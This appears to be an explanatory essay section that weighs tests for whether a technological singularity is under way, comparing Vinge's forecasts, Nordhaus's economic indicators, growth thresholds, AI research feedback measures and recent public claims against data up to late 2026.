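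Whether such a claim can be true depends on the definition of a singularity. Ulam's version, in which human affairs as people knew them could not continue, fits the industrial revolution well. So does a phase transition to a new form of social organisation, the meaning closest to Metaman. Self-improving technology fits too, since steam engines pumped out the mines that supplied their coal. It is doubtful whether the industrial revolution was a prediction horizon. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were wrong about the future, but their errors don't establish that nobody could have predicted it better, and one of them might have done so by considering coal.

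The definition based on extremely rapid progress fits much less well, at least for Britain before 1831, when output per person grew by at most about half a per cent a year. Definitions that require superhuman intelligence exclude Shalizi's case unless markets and bureaucracies count as minds, and Shalizi himself describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, so by his definition the nineteenth century contained no singularity, however much it changed people's lives.

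Under the definitions that do fit, history partly supports Moravec. The engineers who built steam engines understood them, and each improvement made sense to the people who paid for it. A mill owner in 1820 could have sincerely believed he understood what was happening, and he would have been right about his mill but probably as mistaken as Ricardo about where the economy was heading.

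## Tests for a singularity under way and their present results

Unlike the mill owner of 1820, people who wonder today whether a technological singularity is under way have several lists of signs to compare with events, some written by believers and some by sceptics. A list written in advance protects against hindsight bias, provided its signs are specific enough that they could fail to appear.

### Vinge's deadline and symptoms

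In 1993 Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He gave dates so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline, noting the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been promising machine intelligence for thirty years. A little over four years of that period remain. The forecast is the most specific of Vinge's signs, although people in 2030 could still disagree about whether a particular machine counts.

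Vinge based the forecast largely on computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, which meant between 2002 and 2032. The economist William Nordhaus later put the brain at about 10¹⁸ calculations per second (*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, 2017). He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in 2017, though the growth rate he gave implies about 2020. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge reached it in 2022, within Moravec's range. But a minority at the workshop thought single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 would have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

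Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements needed. This is a good test because it specifies a quantity, a period and a cause. The predicted halt did not happen. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but engineers made up for it by running many of them in parallel, and Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014.

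His positive symptoms are vaguer. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until a shrinking elite did all the truly productive work and "true technological unemployment" arrived. In 1998 he added that the unemployment had to persist, and that jobs moving from one sector to another wouldn't count. This makes the test clearer, but he gave no unemployment rate or duration. Someone who loses a job to a machine can't know at the time whether it is the start of lasting unemployment or a temporary gap before a new career.

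The evidence so far covers particular occupations. In the 2026 essay *Peri-Singular*, Pesce writes that programmers were the first to see machines outperform them at much of their work, that copywriters followed in 2025, and that lawyers and financial advisers are next. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7 per cent of working hours involved generative AI in mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. The economy was then far from running out of work for people, though the figures are more than a year old and the share has probably risen since.

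Vinge's other main symptom was that ideas would spread faster. In the 1960s he could easily find ideas that took decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. Nobody kept a record that could settle whether the delay had shortened, and cheaper communication would speed up the spread of ideas even without superhuman intelligence.

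One sign on the 1998 list concerns how engineers build large systems. Vinge thought progress would stall if they kept building them as deterministic software, but that a singularity was likely if they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology. In that case, people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. AI developers now train large neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour, and often can't predict what a network will do. This matches the forecast well, but it shows only that one obstacle Vinge worried about has gone.

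He also expected the most effective research groups to stop being short of scientists and engineers. That sign had not appeared in 2025, since AI companies were still competing for a small number of researchers with enormous pay offers.

### Why cheap computing need not speed up growth

Nordhaus wanted tests that used ordinary economic statistics. He began with the objection that computers can improve very quickly without doing much for the economy, because people need food as well as information, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The economic effect depends on how easily information can replace those other things.

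Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily producers can replace other inputs with computing. If it is above one, producers respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. If it is below one, the share falls, and labour and other slow-growing inputs limit growth however good computers become.

In Nordhaus's model the growth of output is

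g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

Here K is the amount of capital, A is its quality, L is labour, g means a growth rate, and α is roughly capital's share of income. Suppose labour is constant and the quality and amount of capital together grow by 10 per cent a year. Output then grows by 4 per cent a year if α is 0.4 and by 8 per cent if α is 0.8. Faster output growth also makes capital grow faster, because people invest part of the output in new capital. As α approaches one, the economy consists of information capital producing more information capital, and its growth rate rises without limit.

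Nordhaus simulated this with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose quality improved by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passed 80 per cent.

Wages in the same simulation were rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80. Workers received a tiny share of output, but output was so large that they were still rich. Vinge instead expected lasting unemployment as a symptom, so an economist and a reader of Vinge could look for opposite signs in the same labour market. Nordhaus also considered a version in which machines could fully replace one of two kinds of worker. Those workers became worthless to employers while the others prospered, which is closer to what Vinge expected.

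### Six tests, and a newer scoreboard

Nordhaus proposed six tests and applied them to American data, mostly up to about 2014. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of them, adds others, and updates the results every month. The table compares his results with the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching economic singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
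|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | Left out, too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Left out, direction unclear |
| Information's share of capital rises | Weakly positive | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
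| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out for now |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests were therefore positive. Futurism reports two out of seven because it describes his 2015 draft, which had a slightly different list.

Even the positive tests suggested that a singularity was far off. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and that warning signals would give people time to prepare.

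This projection assumes that the trends continue at the same pace, which believers in a singularity deny. It would have given the same answer until an acceleration began. One commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* nevertheless took the slow productivity growth seriously, because periods of slow growth tend to persist. On economic arguments alone, the commenter thought the chance of a singularity by 2100 was probably under half, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. It seems reasonable to use the tests this way, as evidence of how likely an early singularity is rather than as a measure of the time left.

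Of the 12 indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, two count as strong evidence for a transformation, four as mild evidence, six as neutral and none as evidence against it. The lab summarises this as "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Six favourable indicators are less impressive than they sound. For each one, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate how the indicator would have moved if it had stayed at its 2010 level, apart from its usual fluctuations. They count a recent value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would reach at least the 80th percentile by chance.

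But three of the indicators overlap because they measure computers and software in slightly different ways. Each indicator is compared with a flat line from 2010, so one that has kept rising since the 1990s will eventually count as strong evidence. The lab describes both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows a break that AI would have to explain.

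The most direct of the neutral indicators is the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making machines without any paid human labour. The share has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

Economists disagree about which direction some indicators should move. Nordhaus counted a rising ratio of capital to output as a sign of a singularity, whereas the Stanford researchers expect the ratio to fall eventually, as each machine produces more. He wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but they expect rates to rise.

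Rising interest rates could be one of the few economic signs to appear before the growth itself, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must pay them more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page rated interest rates as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence in the July version, though both versions describe them as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Lenders may also want higher rates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing.

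### The argument about a productivity boom

Productivity is the most disputed indicator. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, in which he admitted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this one of the great economic mysteries of the decade. Some people argue that the statistics understate growth because most new apps are free. Nordhaus had tested that explanation. If better computing was improving other industries in ways the computing figures missed, productivity in those industries should have been rising quickly, but it wasn't.

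In February 2026 some economists thought the improvement in productivity had begun. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter while employment there fell. Earlier job cuts probably resulted from overhiring during the pandemic, but the cuts had continued while the industries boomed, so he concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity.

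*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a sceptical reading of the recent productivity figures. Output per hour rises when people produce more, but also when employers cut hours faster than output falls. Between 1995 and 2000 American output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual 3 per cent. Productivity also jumped after the financial crisis of 2009, but mainly because so many people had lost their jobs. CSIS thinks the recent figures look like those from 2009.

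Even if Brown is right, this is not close to a singularity. If AI had doubled what people produced in the 5.7 per cent of working hours that involved it in mid-2025, total output would have risen once, by 5.7 per cent. Most governments would be delighted with a lasting gain of one percentage point a year, but growth would still be far below Nordhaus's 20 per cent.

### Growth thresholds and how late they are

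Other researchers use economic growth itself as the test, rather than indirect signs. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent, output doubles in just over two and a half years.

The threshold has to apply to the whole world, because a single country can grow very fast for reasons unrelated to a singularity. Guyana's economy grew by around 60 per cent in 2022 because it had started exporting oil. World growth of 30 per cent would be much harder to explain in such a way, though it would not by itself show that machines were responsible.

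In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed distinguishing slow from fast takeoffs by how quickly world output doubles. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He meant to settle arguments about the speed of a takeoff, so the test cannot give a result until one is well under way. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, close to Nordhaus's threshold.

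World output currently grows by about 3 per cent a year. At that rate it rises by less than 13 per cent in four years and takes about 23 years to double, so growth is not close to any threshold.

To see how late these tests are, suppose that the growth rate itself starts to double every year.

| Year | Growth of world output | What people can establish at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Nothing unusual |
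| 1 | 6% | The best year since the rebound from the pandemic in 2021 |
| 2 | 12% | Something new is happening |
| 3 | 24% | Growth has passed Nordhaus's 20 per cent |
| 4 | 48% | Growth has passed 30 per cent, and output has doubled within four years |
| 5 | 96% | Output has very nearly doubled in a year |
| 6 | 192% | Output has more than doubled in a year |

This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's comparison. Hardly anyone would need the official thresholds to notice it, since the figures for year 2 would already be front-page news. The thresholds mainly help people agree on a date, and they do so three to six years after the acceleration began, plus the months statisticians need to collect and revise the data.

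These tests would give no useful warning of a takeoff lasting weeks. They would also miss anything that people can't sell. A freely published proof of a famous theorem adds almost nothing to measured output, however much intelligence it took to find.

### Measuring the feedback loop

An intelligence explosion could begin in a laboratory while every economic indicator stayed normal. To detect one, people would need to know whether better AI is making AI improve faster.

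*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. If I is the capability of AI and İ is the rate at which it improves, the strength of the feedback is

p = d log İ / d log I

One test uses an exponent, p, to compare the percentage rise in the rate of improvement with the percentage rise in capability. If the yearly improvement doubles when capability doubles, p is one and growth is exponential. If the improvement triples, p is about 1.6 and capability would reach infinity at a finite date, like von Foerster's population curve. If the improvement rises by only half, p is about 0.6 and the percentage growth rate falls.

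The paper proposes estimating p repeatedly over a moving window of data. Claiming that a singularity is under way would require a p reliably above one and evidence that nothing else, such as electricity or memory, was limiting progress during that period. The second condition matters because a loop can look explosive until it runs short of electricity.

I is hard to measure because the value of p depends on the scale used. Suppose the length of the tasks an AI system can handle doubles every four months. If researchers measure that length in hours, it grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so p is one. If they count doublings instead, the gain is the same every year and p is zero. A scale that stretches out the upper end could push p above one. The systems are the same in each case, so an estimate of p means little unless people have agreed on the scale for some independent reason.

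Thorstad argues that the case for a singularity rests on growth assumptions that its defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have not adequately supported. A reliable estimate of p would be the best reply to him. Without one, people have to rely on less direct measures.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. The company also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

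These two findings are compatible. Suppose research is a series of tasks, AI does a fraction f of the work instantly, and the rest takes people as long as before. Research then runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With f at 0.26, the speed-up is only about 1.35. It reaches 2 when AI does half of the work, and 10 when AI does nine tenths. Supervision takes time too, so the real gain would be smaller. The share of research done by AI could therefore rise sharply for a while before the pace of progress doubled, and the pace could then increase very quickly as AI took over the last few tasks.

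The share also can't show whether the gains will last. Even if AI did all of the research, each improvement could still be harder to make than the one before. By Chalmers's definition, that would not be an intelligence explosion.

### When the measuring instrument runs out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that METR estimates the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

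To estimate a model's time horizon, researchers need some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once the model completes nearly all the tasks, they know only that its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks.

Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 hours and that horizons double every four months. A year later the best model would have a horizon of 128 hours, or about three working weeks. If progress had sped up so that horizons doubled every two months, the figure would be 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. With the old tasks, METR would have to report "at least 16 hours" in both cases, so it could no longer distinguish steady progress from an acceleration when people most wanted to know.

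Writing longer tasks helps, but somebody has to time people doing them. A six-month task needs at least six months of a skilled person's work before it can serve as a test, and several new models may have come out by then. Preparing the next test in time gets harder as AI improves faster.

A test that has become too easy for AI systems is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, because steady exponential progress would also outgrow any fixed set of tasks. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that people could lose track of the pace of change even while watching it carefully.

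### Claims that it has begun

Several prominent people have given their views on whether a singularity is under way without waiting for test results. In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about the idea that people live in a simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in a takeoff happens. The second reading assumes that a singularity has a decisive moment and that nobody could identify it at the time.

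By June 2025 Altman was more confident. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and the takeoff had started. As evidence of a feedback loop, he said AI was already making scientists more productive, including some AI researchers, and he called this a "larval version" of machines that improve themselves. He also wrote that people quickly get used to each new wonder and then expect it.

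This is close to what Moravec told Vinge, except that Altman was describing ordinary users and not people whose own minds had grown. The claim is also hard to test, because if wonders become routine, people should expect a normal week whether or not a singularity is under way. Altman added that an exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is Kelly's argument, and it counts against naming any particular year as the start. Altman also runs a company that sells AI, which gives him a commercial reason to say that the takeoff has begun.

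Pesce, a writer on technology, makes a similar claim as a bystander. When he met Vinge in about 1999, he doubted that the change would be as sudden as Vinge expected, and Vinge roared, "You're a GRADUALIST!" Pesce compared the change to mass extinctions, which look instantaneous in the rocks but took thousands or millions of years. He now calls the present "peri-singular", a period of indefinite length between the time when a singularity was unthinkable and the time when nobody will be able to think of anything else.

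The word describes how many people feel, and Pesce reports that programmers are grieving for skills that used to define them. But he sets no length for the period, so no observation could show that he was wrong about being in one. His example of the board game Go is more informative. A computer beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Lee eventually gave up the game, while other professionals studied the machine's moves and abandoned much of what they had learned. Because Go has a score, the players recognised a superior opponent without needing economic analysis.

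On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was replying to a joke about the hypothesis. He did not name the model he meant or give any evidence in the post. The day before, he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence, so he seems to count the existence of a superintelligent machine as a singularity, even if the machine does not improve itself or transform the economy.

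The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that he had just learned that superintelligence existed, "but we still don’t have level 5 self-driving". A level 5 car can drive anywhere without human help. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots still can't match an untrained eight-year-old.

Whether this refutes Musk depends on the definition. Good required a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and it is debatable whether driving is one. Bostrom required it to surpass them in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills, and a proof is no evidence of either. Nordhaus had made a similar point by asking whether AI could read bedtime stories to children and choose presidential candidates. LeCun's examples show that machines still have large gaps in ability, but these may not matter for an intelligence explosion, since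 a system could be excellent at AI research and very bad at parking a car.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code are probably more than people had ever written in that language. The proof is strong evidence that AI has, in at least one case, gone beyond what unaided mathematicians can do or follow, but Musk's claim was much broader.

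Musk also seems to use the word loosely. According to a news item that srmanuel (2026) copied to an internet forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*, he had welcomed people to the singularity over a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software. The repost is a weak source, but if it is accurate, he was applying the term to a mathematical proof and to a better product from his own company at about the same time.

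In an interview on 7 November, reported in Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô*, Musk said that AI could bring growth of 20 to 30 per cent in world output, worth an extra 25 trillion dollars. If he meant growth every year, that would reach the thresholds of Nordhaus and Davidson. But 25 trillion dollars is roughly a fifth of present world output, which suggests a single increase. If a gain of 25 per cent took ten years, it would add a little over two percentage points to annual growth, and the world economy would still be growing by less than 6 per cent a year.

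More than 20 researchers made a more careful claim in September 2026. According to the magazine Exame, they said that AI might develop too fast to control in the coming years, and that some tentative extrapolations suggested AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They were forecasting the conditions for an intelligence explosion, not announcing that one had happened. Their date is specific enough to check, but such extrapolations need good measurements of the length of tasks AI can handle, and METR's difficulty shows that these have become hard to get.

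The table sets out the best test for each of the main definitions and how it stood in late November 2026.

| Definition | Best available test | Present result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | Met long ago |
| Superintelligence | Machines beat the best people in practically every field | Not met. Superhuman in some fields, with large gaps in others. Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030 |
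| Intelligence explosion | Feedback strength stays above one, with no shortage of resources holding progress back | Not shown. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research, without a sustained doubling of the pace |
| Economic singularity (Nordhaus) | World output grows by more than 20 per cent a year | Not met. Growth is about 3 per cent |
| Verticality | World output doubles within a year | Not met. Doubling takes about 23 years at present growth |
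| Progress beyond unaided people | Specialists can no longer follow new work in their own field | Met for at least one famous proof, with no general measure |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasts stay useful for fewer and fewer years ahead | Unknown, because people have not agreed on a measure |
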